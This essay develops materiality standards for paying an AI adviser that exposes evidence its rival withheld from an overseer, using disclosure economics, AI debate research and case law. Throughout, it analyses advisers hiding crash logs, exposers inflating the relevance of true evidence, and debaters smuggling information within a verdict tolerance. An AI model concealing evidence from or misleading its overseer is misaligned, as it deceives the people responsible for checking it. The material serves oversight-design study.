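# Materiality standards for rewarding the exposure of omitted evidence

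## Two advisers, a missing piece of evidence and a reward

A materiality standard is a rule for deciding whether missing evidence mattered enough to have consequences. Courts apply such standards to companies that leave facts out of their filings, prosecutors who keep evidence from the defence, and inventors who don't tell the patent office about earlier work. Such a standard is also needed when two AI systems with opposed goals advise someone on a decision, and one of them earns a reward for revealing what the other left out. Without one, the easiest way to earn the reward is to find a minor fact that the rival never mentioned and call it decisive.

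The *decision-maker* is the person or AI judge who chooses an action after hearing both advisers. An *omission* is relevant evidence that an adviser had and did not present. *Exposure* is the rival's presentation of that evidence, with a claim about how much it matters, and the *exposer* is the adviser who reveals the omission and asks for the reward. Nearly all the difficulty comes from the claim about importance. A decision-maker can usually find out whether a document is genuine, but it is harder to work out how much the document should have changed a decision, and the exposer who offers to help with that judgment stands to receive the reward.

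### A software change and a crash log

An overseer has to approve or reject a change to a piece of software. Approving a safe change is worth +10, approving a faulty one is worth −50, and rejecting is worth 0 either way. On what the overseer has heard so far the probability of a fault is 0.10, so approval is worth

$$0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4,$$

and the overseer should approve. More generally, if the probability of a fault is $q$, approval is worth $10 - 60q$. That reaches zero at $q = 1/6$, and above 1/6 rejection is better.

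One adviser argues for approval, the other for rejection. The adviser for approval had a crash log from a test run and left it out; the rival puts it in front of the overseer. Whether anyone should pay for this depends on where the log moves the 0.10. If it moves the probability to 0.12, approval is still worth 2.8 and the overseer would have approved anyway. If it moves the probability to 0.25, approval is worth −5 and the overseer was about to make a mistake. (Nobody can read either number off the log itself. That takes some idea of how often safe changes crash in testing, compared with faulty ones.)

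### True, relevant, important, blameworthy

People arguing about withheld evidence tend to mix up four questions: whether the evidence is true, whether it is relevant, whether it mattered, and whether the rival was at fault for leaving it out.

The log is true, in the sense used here, if it came from this test run and nobody edited it. It is relevant if it has some bearing on the fact at issue, which is a low bar. A crash in the changed code bears on whether the change is faulty, but a crash in an unrelated program that happened to share the test machine doesn't, even if the log is authentic. A log that raises the probability of a fault from 0.10 to 0.101 is also relevant, but no sane overseer would give a large reward for exposing it. A materiality standard has to determine whether the evidence mattered, which truth and relevance don't settle.

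Fault is about the adviser and what it knew. Suppose the test run produced forty thousand lines of output and the adviser honestly mistook this crash for a glitch in the test machine. The omission may have mattered a great deal, but the adviser only misjudged. Now suppose the adviser deliberately buried the log, which described a bug the overseer already knew about. That adviser behaved badly but did the overseer no harm. Because the reward and the penalty can rest on different findings, a scheme could sensibly pay for exposing the omission in the first case without penalizing the adviser, and in the second case punish the adviser while paying the exposer little.

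### Why silence should give an adviser away

An economist might object that the reward is unnecessary, because a sensible overseer will already hold the adviser's silence against it. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) gives the classic version of this argument. In it, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and earns a commission that rises with the quantity sold. He may report or conceal any of the data but cannot misreport it. The buyer knows all this, hears the report and decides how much to buy.

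Milgrom proves that in every equilibrium where the buyer responds sensibly to any report, the salesman discloses everything that bears on the purchase. The salesman can always show everything, so whatever he does instead must sell at least as much. The buyer's estimate of quality after the actual report is therefore never lower than it would have been after full disclosure. But a buyer who understands the salesman's habits is right on average, so the two estimates have the same average. Since the first is never below the second, they must be equal (except in cases of probability zero), and the salesman gains nothing by concealing evidence.

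Economists call this result *unraveling*, after an informal version of the argument. The seller with the best product discloses its quality to separate himself from the rest. This lowers the average quality among the silent sellers, so the seller with the next best product discloses too, and so on until buyers can infer that a silent seller has the worst product. Milgrom notes that Sanford Grossman had given essentially the same argument, and economists usually cite Milgrom together with Grossman's published 1981 paper. If the result applied to the software change, an adviser who said nothing about crashes would in effect reveal what the log shows.

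The software overseer, however, makes a yes-or-no choice, while Milgrom's buyer picks a quantity. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, point out that this is enough to stop the unraveling. A seller with a good product gains nothing by proving that it is better than a mediocre one if the buyer will buy anyway. Suppose the overall fault probability of 0.10 is an average over two sorts of change, with three quarters of changes at 0.05 and one quarter at 0.25. If an adviser who knows which sort it has says nothing in either case, the overseer has only the 0.10 to go on and approves everything, for an average value of 4. With full disclosure, the overseer would turn down the risky quarter and average 5.25. The silence can last because neither sort of adviser has any reason to disclose.

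Milgrom himself pointed out a larger limitation of his model. The buyer can verify both the product data and the statement "I have reported everything I know", so he can tell when the salesman is withholding something. Milgrom suggested that the amount of data could instead be random and unverifiable, but he didn't develop the idea. Four years later Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. Later economists took from his paper the idea of a sender who may have no evidence and cannot prove that he has none, which lets a sender with bad news pass for one who has no evidence.

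Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, give a formula for what a listener should believe after silence in Dye's setting. In a slightly simplified form, let $\pi$ be the belief beforehand, $p$ the probability that the adviser has test results, $h$ the probability that the results are of the kind it would hide, and $b$ the probability of a fault given results of that kind. Then

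$$\text{belief after silence} = \frac{(1-p)\,\pi + p\,h\,b}{(1-p) + p\,h}.$$

In an example with the same two sorts of change as above, the adviser shows clean results whenever it has them and hides crash logs, so that $\pi = 0.10$, $h = 0.25$ and $b = 0.25$. If the overseer is certain that the adviser ran the tests ($p = 1$), silence implies a fault probability of 0.25 and the overseer rejects. If there is only an even chance that the adviser ran them ($p = 0.5$), silence implies a fault probability of only 0.13. That is under 1/6, so the overseer approves, even when the adviser is hiding a crash log. The overseer switches from approving to rejecting at about $p = 0.76$. Below that, too many of the silent advisers have no crash log to hide for the overseer to reject them all. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) finds the same pattern across several later models. Unraveling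 fails in them when the listener doesn't know how much evidence the sender has and the sender cannot prove a lack of it.

### What a rival adds, and what it doesn't

All of this also assumes a listener who reasons about motives. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) lists naive listeners among the known obstacles to unraveling, along with disclosure costs and the listener's uncertainty, studied by Dye, about whether the evidence exists. A second adviser seems to remedy naivety. If the adviser for approval hides the crash log, the adviser for rejection has good reason to produce it, and the overseer doesn't have to reason about either adviser's motives.

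Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, tested this conventional wisdom and found it partly right. A sophisticated listener who knows the relevant variables and the parties' preferences may not need competition. For an unsophisticated or poorly informed listener, competition is not enough in general, but if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, it can reduce or even eliminate the listener's need for scepticism and prior knowledge. *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021) restates the point for a choice between two alternatives: the decision-maker can always choose correctly when both senders are well informed and misreporting is prohibitively costly.

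That depends on the rival being well informed, because it can expose the crash log only if it can get hold of it. Kartik and colleagues study senders who each draw their own separate evidence, so neither can reveal what the other has. They find that a rival's presence doesn't change what a sender discloses, as long as disclosing and concealing are both free. Each sender wants to make the best impression with its own message, whatever the other one says. The listener still benefits from hearing two messages.

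This changes if concealment can bring a penalty, say because an auditor may discover it later. (Kartik and colleagues mention Honda, which US regulators fined $70 million in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims.) Suppose an adviser is indifferent between hiding a log and disclosing it. The log must be worse than what the overseer would infer from silence, since otherwise hiding it wouldn't be worth the risk. The adviser believes its own log, so it expects the rival's evidence to pull the overseer, on average, towards what the log shows. Hiding the log therefore helps the adviser less than it would with no rival, so the adviser discloses more.

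If disclosing evidence is costly, rather than concealing it, the logic reverses. An adviser that is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent holds slightly better evidence than its silence suggests. It expects the rival's message to correct the overseer's impression without its having to disclose, so it keeps its evidence to itself. Kartik and colleagues show that adding a second adviser can then leave a decision-maker worse off, even if that adviser has the opposite bias.

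A penalty for exposed omissions is a concealment cost, so in this model it pushes in the right direction. But that cost is the same whether the sender conceals something trivial or something damning, and if it is high enough the sender discloses everything. Full disclosure also fails an overseer with limited time. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only a fixed number of the available facts, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman presents the most favourable ones and the buyer expects this. Anyone who advises a busy overseer has to leave things out. A scheme that penalised every omission equally would punish advisers for being brief, which is the basic reason to include a materiality standard.

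### AI debate

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI researchers Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed using competition between advisers to oversee AI systems that know more than their judges. Two AI agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks as the winner the agent that gave the most true and useful information. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. If that holds, the researchers hope that the best strategy for both agents is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible and to find details that the other missed. They also suggest telling the judge to punish behaviour that the opponent has shown to be misleading.

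In the running example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Bali looks better until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Alice's point was true and relevant, and Bob had left it out, but it looked decisive only until he replied. A judge who had rewarded Alice immediately would have rewarded her for exposing an omission that mattered very little.

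Irving and colleagues let a debater win by exposing a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments. This rule suits a case that fails if any one step fails. They acknowledge that it works less well for a case that adds up many pieces of weak evidence, and suggest that debaters then state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it. A crash log is this kind of weak evidence because it only shifts a probability, and the dispute is entirely about how far.

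Theoretical work since then has mostly been about whether a weak judge can reach the correct verdict. For example, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed an assumption that the honest debater could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. One of the paper's protocols happens to contain a materiality standard. A debater reports a probability at each step of a long computation, and the opponent may challenge any report. The judge then takes its own samples and rules against the debater only if the report is off by more than a set tolerance, since smaller errors can't change the final answer much.

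*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) examines what a debater can do within that tolerance. Small biases that don't change its chance of winning can still carry information about a matter outside the question under debate, and the total information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. More broadly, the paper argues that even when the verdict is correct, debaters can choose which true claims to present and how to frame them. A tolerance that doesn't harm the verdict may therefore still harm what else the judge takes away from the debate.

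### Paying for trivia, refusing to pay for what mattered

A materiality standard can go wrong in two directions, and the first is rewarding trivia. Suppose the crash log moves the probability of a fault only to 0.12, and the exposer still gets the reward. Exposers will then search the files for similarly minor omissions. Advisers will protect themselves by attaching every log they have, and the overseer will have to read them all. If the exposure also persuades the overseer to reject the change, the rejection loses the 2.8 that approval was worth.

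The opposite error is withholding the reward for evidence that mattered. Suppose the log moves the probability that the software is broken to 0.25, but the standard requires something close to proof. Searching a rival's files takes effort, and an exposer who expects no reward won't do it. The adviser for approval can then safely omit such logs, and each resulting approval leaves the overseer 5 worse off on average than rejecting would. A stricter standard makes the first error less common and the second more common, so where to set it depends on how much harm each does. In this example the harms are fairly lopsided, because a faulty change does five times as much harm as a safe one does good.

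An exposer benefits from making this trade-off look easier than it is. *Inflated relevance* is an exposer's claim that true evidence matters more than it does, as when the log supports 0.12 and the exposer says 0.40. Fact-checking won't catch this, because the log is authentic, it concerns the right software, and the rival did leave it out, perhaps on purpose. Only the 0.40 figure is false, and the overseer has no document to check it against.

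## Would the decision have been different?

The obvious way to check an exposer's claim that a log was decisive is to ask whether the overseer would have decided differently with it. Under the *outcome-change test*, omitted evidence is material only if the answer is yes. Lawyers call this "but-for" materiality: but for the omission, the decision would have gone another way. Write $D$ for everything the decision-maker heard, $e$ for the omitted evidence, and $a(\cdot)$ for the action that the decision-maker chooses on a given body of evidence. Then $e$ is material if and only if

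$$a(D \text{ with } e) \neq a(D).$$

The two sides have to describe the same decision-maker at the same moment, with the same options and the same stakes.

Whether the crash log would have changed the decision on the software change depends on how strongly it points to a fault. This is measured by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely the log is if the change is faulty than if it is safe. If one in five faulty changes and one in twenty safe changes crash like this in testing, the ratio is 0.20/0.05 = 4. The overseer multiplies the odds of a fault by this ratio. A probability of 0.10 means odds of 1 to 9, so a log with a ratio of 4 makes the odds 4 to 9, which is a probability of 4/13, or about 0.31. Approval is then worth about −8.5, so the overseer rejects the change and the log was material. A log with a ratio of 1.5 raises the probability only to 1/7, or about 0.14.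 Approval is still worth about 1.4, so the overseer approves the change anyway and the omitted log was not material.

The overseer switches at a probability of 1/6, which means odds of 1 to 5. The ratio at which a log becomes decisive is therefore

$$L^* = \frac{\text{odds at which the decision switches}}{\text{odds on the evidence already heard}} = \frac{1/5}{1/9} = 1.8.$$

This formula contains only the stakes and the rest of the evidence, not anything about the log itself, so the same log can be material to one decision but not another.

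### From "could have" to "would have"

With exact numbers, the test gives a yes or no answer. But a reviewer looking back at a real decision can usually only guess how the overseer would have read the log. Suppose the reviewer thinks there is a 30% chance that the overseer would have given the log a ratio of 4, and a 70% chance of 1.5. The chance of a different decision is then 30%, and whether that is enough depends on the materiality standard.

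| Standard | What the exposer has to show | A log with a 30% chance of changing the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Capable of influencing the decision | The log could predictably have affected it | Material |
| Important to a reasonable decider | A sensible overseer would have given the log real weight | Probably material |
| Reasonably probable to change the result | The chance is high enough to shake confidence in the decision, even if it is below one half | Arguable |
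| More likely than not to change the result | The chance is above one half | Immaterial |
| Certain to change the result | There is no realistic doubt | Immaterial |

The last two rows are the outcome-change test with different burdens of proof. American courts use the standard in the middle row for evidence that prosecutors withhold, under *Brady v. Maryland*, and a US appeals court moved patent law to but-for materiality in *Therasense* in 2011. The order of the top two rows is approximate because one concerns the evidence's potential and the other concerns a sensible person's priorities.

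The standard wording for the top row comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kungys v. United States* (1988). Juozas Kungys gave a false date and place of birth when he applied for an American visa in 1947 and for citizenship in 1954, and in 1982 the government sued to revoke his citizenship. The Court held that a concealment or misrepresentation is material if it had "a natural tendency to influence" the officials' decision. The government did not have to show that a wrong decision was more likely than not. The Court considered the chance that the truth would have led to an investigation and the chance that the investigation would have found disqualifying facts. It thought it would matter little whether these were 100% and 20%, 51% and 51%, or even 30% and 30%, which give combined chances of 20%, 26% and 9%. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Elements Of Perjury*, an archived guide for prosecutors,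 applies the same wording to false testimony, which can be material even if it influenced no one.

Justice Scalia, writing a further part of the opinion for only three justices, gave two reasons for accepting 9%. He argued that but-for causation is too hard to prove many years later, and he thought that requiring such proof would reward liars. If an applicant had lied about being an SS officer at Dachau, the government could do nothing about the lie without clear proof, after forty years of disappearing evidence, that he had committed war crimes. Three other justices disagreed, because they saw eligibility for citizenship as an objective matter and so thought the government had to prove that Kungys was in fact ineligible.

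Scalia's solution was to shift the burden of proof. Once the government shows a material misrepresentation, the citizen is presumed unqualified, but can rebut this by showing that he met the requirement the lie concerned. For the software change, the exposer would show that the log could predictably have affected approval, and the adviser who hid it would then have to show that approval was right anyway. This makes sense when that adviser holds the test records. But it also lets someone who exposes a trivial omission force a rival to do laborious work after proving little themselves.

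The appeals court had reasoned that a truthful answer in 1954 would have conflicted with Kungys's visa papers and so led to an investigation or a refusal. Scalia replied that the right comparison is with officials who know the true date and place of birth, not with officials who have caught the applicant in an inconsistency. Otherwise a harmless falsehood becomes material just because someone told it twice. The same problem arises for the software overseer, which may reject the change on learning that an adviser hid a log, because it no longer trusts the adviser. That distrust may well be justified, but it doesn't depend on what the log contained. If it counted towards the reward, an exposer could make any unimportant file material by stressing that the rival had hidden it. So "$D$ with $e$" has to mean what the overseer would have done if the adviser had handed over the log at the start.

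### A test that depends on where the decision stood

Even with the right comparison, the outcome-change test gives odd answers when a decision is close. If the other evidence had already put the probability of a fault at 0.16, just under the switching point, approval would be worth only 0.4. A log with a ratio of 1.1, which is very weak evidence, would raise the probability to 0.173 and make approval worth about −0.4, so the overseer would reject. Because this log changes the decision, it is exactly as material under the test as the log with a ratio of 4, although switching to rejection saved the overseer about 8.5 in that case and would save only 0.4 in this one.

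By contrast, when a decision has plenty of other support, even strong evidence may not change it. If the rest of the evidence puts the probability of a fault at 0.01, a log needs a likelihood ratio of nearly 20 to change the decision. An adviser could omit a log with a ratio of 15, which would have raised the probability thirteenfold to 0.13, and go unpunished under the test. An adviser can therefore safely hide more when its honest case is stronger. That may be tolerable for a single approval, since the overseer still made the right choice given all the evidence. It is a poor rule for an adviser that will make hundreds of cases, because the adviser learns that it can conceal evidence without penalty whenever the rest of its case is strong enough.

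Giving the overseer more options would partly solve this problem. An overseer who could also order another round of tests might have done so at 0.13 but not at 0.01, and the log would then have changed the decision. The result of the materiality test therefore depends partly on how many options the decision-maker had.

Exposing only some of the omitted evidence can also change a decision for the worse. Suppose the adviser left out both the crash log and a clean rerun of the same test, with a combined likelihood ratio of only 4/3. With both, the probability of a fault is about 0.13 and the overseer should approve. If an exposer produces only the crash log, the overseer rejects the change and loses about 2.3. Read literally, the definition makes the crash log material, because adding it to what the overseer heard changes the decision. The obvious fix is to add everything the adviser left out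 on the same point, but someone has to find it, and the exposer has no reason to help.

This is different from a decision that turns out badly. In this example, nine of every thirteen changes with a log of ratio 4 are safe, so most rejections based on the log will prove unnecessary, but they are still right because a faulty change does so much harm. A reviewer who waits to see whether the software would have failed is judging the overseer's luck as well as the log.

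### Whose decision?

The answer also depends on the overseer. If the test is based on what the actual overseer would have decided, nearly every omission is immaterial when that overseer approves anything that compiles, and even trivial omissions are material when the overseer panics at every crash. A test based on a reasonable overseer is more consistent, but it may reward the exposer for evidence that the actual overseer would have ignored.

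English judges have disagreed about this choice in commercial insurance. A business buying insurance has to tell the insurer every material circumstance, and under the old law an insurer who discovered an omission could cancel the whole policy, even after a claim had come in. In *Pan Atlantic v Pine Top*, a 1994 House of Lords case, a broker seeking reinsurance had reported losses of $235,768 for 1981 when the true figure was $468,168. *The English law of non-disclosure revised* (Fancourt and Gouge, 1994) describes a problem with each test. The statute referred to the judgment of a "prudent insurer". An over-enthusiastic underwriter might have accepted the risk even with all the facts, but once claims came in he could escape the policy by pointing to what a more cautious insurer would have done. If only the actual insurer's judgment counted, he could insist that a fact was material even if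 no rational insurer would care about it.

The Lords required both that the omitted fact would influence a prudent insurer and that the omission induced the actual insurer to make the contract on those terms. They split three to two over how strong the influence on the prudent insurer must be. Lord Mustill, for the majority, held that a fact can influence a decision without changing it, so it is enough that a prudent insurer would have taken the fact into account. He argued that a buyer can judge this in advance but can hardly tell which fact would change the decision, and that of six relevant facts, perhaps none would do so alone. Lord Lloyd, dissenting, wanted a fact that would have led a prudent insurer to refuse the risk or change the premium. He thought it simpler to ask what an insurer would have done than what he would have wanted to know, and expected expert underwriters to disagree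 at least as much about the second question.

Mustill's best argument is that a duty to disclose only evidence that would change the decision would require advisers, while preparing their cases, to predict the overseer's threshold and what else the overseer will hear. Both are known by the time anyone claims a reward. A scheme can therefore tell advisers to disclose whatever a sensible overseer would weigh, but reward someone for exposing an omission only if the omitted evidence would have changed the decision.

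For commercial insurance, the UK's *Insurance Act 2015* broadly keeps the prudent insurer as the measure of what a buyer must disclose. It also requires the disclosure to be reasonably clear and accessible, which, as Mishcon de Reya's *The Insurance Act 2015 10 years on what have we learned* notes, discourages "data dumps". However, the insurer has a remedy only if it shows that, without the breach, it would have refused the contract or insisted on different terms.

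The Act also replaced the all-or-nothing remedy. If an insurer charged a premium of 1,000 but would have charged 1,500 had it known the full facts, it pays two thirds of the claim, or 60,000 on a claim of 90,000. If it would have refused the risk, it can cancel the policy and return the premiums. According to the official notes to the *Insurance Act 2015*, these remedies apply when the buyer's breach was neither deliberate nor reckless. If the breach was deliberate or reckless, the insurer can cancel the policy and keep the premiums, but it must still first show that it would have acted differently.

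A premium can change by any amount, so almost any relevant fact would have changed it slightly, and a test based only on whether the outcome would have changed would count trivial omissions. The Act solves this by scaling the remedy to the change in premium, so an omission that would have raised the premium from 1,000 to 1,010 reduces the claim by only 1%. The software overseer can only approve or reject, and for a choice like that the insurance remedy is still all or nothing.

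### Finding out what the decider would have done

Any test based on the actual decider needs evidence of what that person or system would have done, and the easiest source is the decider's own account. The England and Wales Court of Appeal's decision in *Assicurazioni Generali SpA v Arab Insurance Group (B.S.C.)* (2002) illustrates how far such an account can be relied on. Arab Insurance Group, a Bahraini company, had taken a 7.5% share of a package of American building risks. It later refused to pay, partly because it had understood that Munich Re, another reinsurer, was participating in the whole package. Munich Re had taken only the property section, not the riskier liability section.

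An underwriter for the group, Mr Anderberg, suggested in his written statement that the group wouldn't have participated without Munich Re. Under cross-examination he said he was sure it would have participated anyway, and called Munich Re a "comfort factor". His own side's lawyer then asked what he would have done if someone had told him, just before he accepted, that Munich Re was not in the liability section. He said he would have asked why, and would have declined without a satisfactory explanation. The trial judge found that Munich Re had played no part in the decision. Two of the three appeal judges let that finding stand, and the third saw the evidence differently.

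Anderberg may have been telling the truth, because the lawyers had asked him to imagine two different deals, one in which Munich Re was absent and one in which he learned at the last minute that it had avoided the larger and riskier part. *Inducement in Insurance Law* (Hemsworth, 1999) questions whether inducement should work identically for omissions and false statements. A similar difficulty arises here because "without the omission" can describe more than one course of events, and an exposer who phrases the question can choose the one that suits it.

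Past conduct is harder to describe in one's own favour. In *Universal Health Services, Inc. v. United States* (2016), a U.S. Supreme Court case usually called *Escobar*, a mental health clinic had billed Medicaid, the public insurance programme for poor patients, without disclosing that many of its staff were unlicensed. A teenage patient had died after a seizure, and her mother and stepfather sued the clinic's owner for defrauding the government. The government argued that a violation is material whenever the payer would have been entitled to refuse payment. Its lawyers accepted that, under this standard, a health contractor that failed to disclose breaking a rule about buying American-made staplers would be liable for fraud.

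In *Escobar*, the justices held that an option to refuse payment is not enough to make a violation material, because materiality depends on the effect on the recipient's "likely or actual behavior". If the government consistently refuses to pay over a certain violation, that helps to show that the violation is material. If it pays a claim in full despite actually knowing of the violation, that is "very strong evidence" that the violation is not material. SCOTUSblog read this as making an item material only if it determines the outcome. That goes a little too far, since the Court also quoted the old "natural tendency" wording from *Kungys* without replacing it. In practice, though, *Escobar* made materiality depend much more on what the payer would actually have done.

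A software overseer's past approvals provide the same kind of evidence. If it has approved thirty changes with full knowledge of crash logs like this one, the exposer will struggle to show that this log would have stopped the thirty-first. (Approvals by an overseer that did not know about the logs are not evidence either way.) The overseer made the thirty approvals before anyone had a reward at stake, so the prospect of a reward could not have influenced them. But it may have been wrong all thirty times, and a standard based only on its behaviour would then make crash logs permanently safe to hide. The payer in *Escobar* could also have kept paying for reasons unrelated to the violation, such as patients having nowhere else to go.

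American tort law, as the justices summarised it, treats a matter as material if a reasonable person would attach importance to it, or if the speaker knew or had reason to know that this particular recipient does. This protects listeners with unusual concerns. English insurance law requires both of its conditions to be met, which protects the speaker from a listener who invents such concerns afterwards. The English rule is closer to what an adviser needs when a rival is rewarded for finding the adviser's omissions.

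### An exposer who misleads the decider

How much an exposer must exaggerate to pass the outcome-change test depends on how close the decision already was to changing. If a log's true ratio is 1.5 and the other evidence puts the probability of a fault at 0.01, the exposer must persuade the overseer that the ratio is nearly 20, about thirteen times its true value. An overseer with any experience of crash logs might well doubt that. If the other evidence puts the probability at 0.10, the exposer only needs to get the ratio above 1.8, an exaggeration of a fifth. The test therefore filters out trivia well when the decision was never in doubt, but poorly when a little exaggeration is enough to change it.

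The test filters nothing if the overseer's own word settles whether it is met. Suppose the exposer claims a ratio of 4 for that log, when the correct ratio is 1.5, and the overseer, starting from 0.10, believes it and rejects a change worth 1.4. Asked later whether the log made a difference, the overseer truthfully answers yes, and the exposer collects a reward for having misled it. Also requiring that the log would have mattered to a reasonable overseer doesn't help under Mustill's standard, because a prudent overseer would have taken a log with a ratio of 1.5 into account. Lloyd's stricter version would deny the reward, because a prudent overseer would have read the log correctly, arrived at 1/7 and approved the change.

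For that to work, someone other than the exposer has to determine the ratio, and there may be little data to base it on. The figure of 4 might mean that four of 20 earlier faulty changes crashed this way, compared with one of 20 safe ones. If three of the safe ones had crashed, the ratio would be 1.33 and the log would be immaterial. An exposer who can choose which earlier changes count as comparable can therefore influence the ratio without misstating any numbers.

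## The value of the omitted information to the decision

The outcome-change test treats an omission that lowered the overseer's payoff by 8.5 the same as one that lowered it by 0.4, as long as both changed the decision. Decision theorists measure how much better the overseer could have done with the log, in the same units as the payoffs, and call this the *value of information*. The decision analyst Ronald Howard set out the classic version in a 1966 article, *Information Value Theory*. In his example, a company bids for a contract without knowing what the work will cost or how low its competitors will bid, and Howard works out what it should pay someone who could reveal one of these numbers. With his figures, learning the lowest competing bid is worth 27 times as much as learning the company's own cost, mostly because a company that knows the bid can bid just below it. Howard concluded that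 probabilities alone can't measure how much an uncertainty matters to a decision-maker, because that also depends on the consequences.

For the software change, let $\omega$ be the true state (faulty or safe), $a$ the action (approve or reject) and $u(a,\omega)$ the payoff from that action in that state. Let $q$ be the probability of a fault on the evidence heard so far, $E_q$ an average taken with that probability, and $a^*(q)$ the action with the best average payoff. That best payoff is

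$$V(q) = \max_a E_q[u(a,\omega)] = \max(10 - 60q,\ 0).$$

Now suppose that a test can produce several results. Write $P(s)$ for the chance of result $s$ and $p_s$ for the probability of a fault after seeing it. The *expected value of information* is the average gain from learning the result, computed before anyone knows it:

$$\sum_s P(s)\,V(p_s) - V(q).$$

### Three values for one crash

Take a test that crashes on 80% of faulty changes and 20% of safe ones. With one change in ten faulty, it crashes in 26% of cases. After a crash the probability of a fault is 4/13, or about 0.31, and the overseer rejects and gets 0. After a clean run the probability is about 0.03 and approval is worth 8.38. The expected value of the test is therefore

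$$0.26 \times 0 + 0.74 \times 8.38 - 4 = 2.2,$$

which is the most the overseer should pay to have someone run it. (Certainty about the fault would be worth 5.)

Once the overseer knows that the test crashed, the calculation changes. The *value of the disclosed item* is the expected gain from acting on evidence whose content is known. If the evidence moves the probability from $q$ to $p$, this is

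$$v(p,q) = E_p[u(a^*(p),\omega)] - E_p[u(a^*(q),\omega)].$$

Both terms use the new probability and differ only in the action. At a probability of 4/13, rejecting is worth 0 and approving, which the overseer would otherwise have done, is worth −8.46, so the crash log is worth 8.46. A clean result would have been worth nothing, because the overseer was going to approve anyway. The average over both results is therefore 0.26 × 8.46, which is again 2.2.

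The *realised gain* is the difference the revised decision made, measured once the true state is known. Rejecting the change saved 50 if it was faulty and lost 10 if it was safe. With a fault probability of 4/13, the average gain is 8.46.

Expected value is suited to questions about sources, such as whether to run a test or read a certain kind of file, but it is the wrong measure for an adviser who already knew the result. The test in the previous section crashed on one in five faulty changes and one in twenty safe ones, so a crash also had a likelihood ratio of 4, and knowing about it was also worth 8.46. But that test crashes in only 6.5% of cases, so its expected value is 0.55. A standard built on expected value would treat hiding the same crash as a quarter as serious because the test rarely crashes.

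The realised gain is attractive because nobody has to agree on any probabilities, only find out whether the software was faulty. But it depends heavily on luck, and if the software was rejected, people may never learn whether it was faulty, because nobody released it. The value of the disclosed item matches materiality best, but it requires a probability that both advisers will dispute.

### Comparing tests when nobody agrees on the stakes

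A definition taken up in the statistician David Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) can avoid some of that dispute. One experiment is more informative than another if any expected loss attainable with the second is also attainable with the first, whatever the losses are. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives an equivalent condition, that adding randomness to the better signal can generate the worse one. The two crash tests satisfy it. If someone runs the 80%/20% test and throws away three quarters of the crash reports at random, the result is a test that reports a crash for 20% of faulty changes and 5% of safe ones. No overseer who reads the results correctly can do better with the thinned-out version, however large the loss from a fault.

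Blackwell (1953) notes in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* that when there are only two possible states, tests can be compared by their two kinds of error, here false alarms and missed faults. Many pairs of tests still have no ranking. A new test that crashes on 40% of faulty changes and 2% of safe ones misses more faults than the old 80%/20% test, but its crashes are 20 times as likely on a faulty change as on a safe one. Randomly thinning the old test's results could not produce that ratio. If one change in ten is faulty, the new test is worth 1.8 and the old one 2.2. If one in fifty is faulty, the new test is worth 0.2 and the old one nothing, because the overseer would approve the change even after a crash on the old test.

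Blackwell's ordering compares whole sources of evidence, so it can't put a value on a single crash log, and it doesn't measure how much better one source is than another. It is useful when an adviser has filtered a set of results before passing them on. The filtered set is never better than the full one, whatever the stakes, provided that the overseer reads both correctly and that reading is free. I. J. Good's related theorem says that free evidence is worth having. *The Value of Knowledge*, an essay on that theorem, lists conditions for it to hold, including that the experiment doesn't affect the state and that the same actions are available afterwards. A test that damages the software breaks the first condition, and a test that runs past the deadline for rejection breaks the second.

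### Evidence that moves a belief but not a decision

A log with a ratio of 1.5 raises the probability of a fault from 0.10 to 0.14, an increase of more than two fifths. The overseer approves with or without the log, so the two terms in $v(p,q)$ are equal and the log, however accurate, has zero value for this decision.

So far this agrees with the outcome-change test, but the two differ near the switching point. *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (Frankel and Kamenica, 2019) derives the value of evidence for any choice between two actions. The value is zero unless the belief crosses the switching point, and otherwise it is proportional to how far beyond the point the belief ends up. For the software change, evidence that turns an approval into a rejection has a value of $60 \times (p - 1/6)$. The weak log that raised the probability from 0.16 to 0.173 therefore has a value of 0.4, whereas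 the outcome-change test treats it as fully material.

The value of the omitted information still jumps at the point where the overseer switches to rejecting. Moving the overseer's estimate from 0.16 to 0.31 is worth about 8.6, but moving it from 0.17 to 0.31 is worth nothing, because an overseer at 0.17 was already going to reject. The adviser for rejection can therefore get a lot of credit or none for the same log, depending on a difference of 0.01 in the overseer's earlier estimate.

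An obvious objection is that evidence with no value today may have value tomorrow. The overseer who approves the software still has to decide how closely to watch it and whether to let other teams build on it. A second log may also turn up. Two independent logs with a ratio of 1.5 have a combined ratio of 2.25, enough to change the decision, although each alone is worthless. (How to divide the credit between them is a separate problem.)

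The reply is to compute the log's value over every decision it bears on. Suppose the overseer can also approve the change and keep an engineer on call, which costs 1 and saves 8 if there is a fault. When the probability of a fault is 0.10, the expected saving is 0.80, so the engineer isn't worth the money. At 1/7 the expected saving is 1.14, so the log is now worth 0.14. That seems about right for a minor piece of evidence, since it gets roughly a sixtieth of the credit that the log with a ratio of 4 gets.

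The overseer has to set the list of decisions before anyone claims a reward. Otherwise, for almost any relevant file, a clever exposer could think of some decision, by someone, so close that the file would have changed it.

### Measures that ignore the decision

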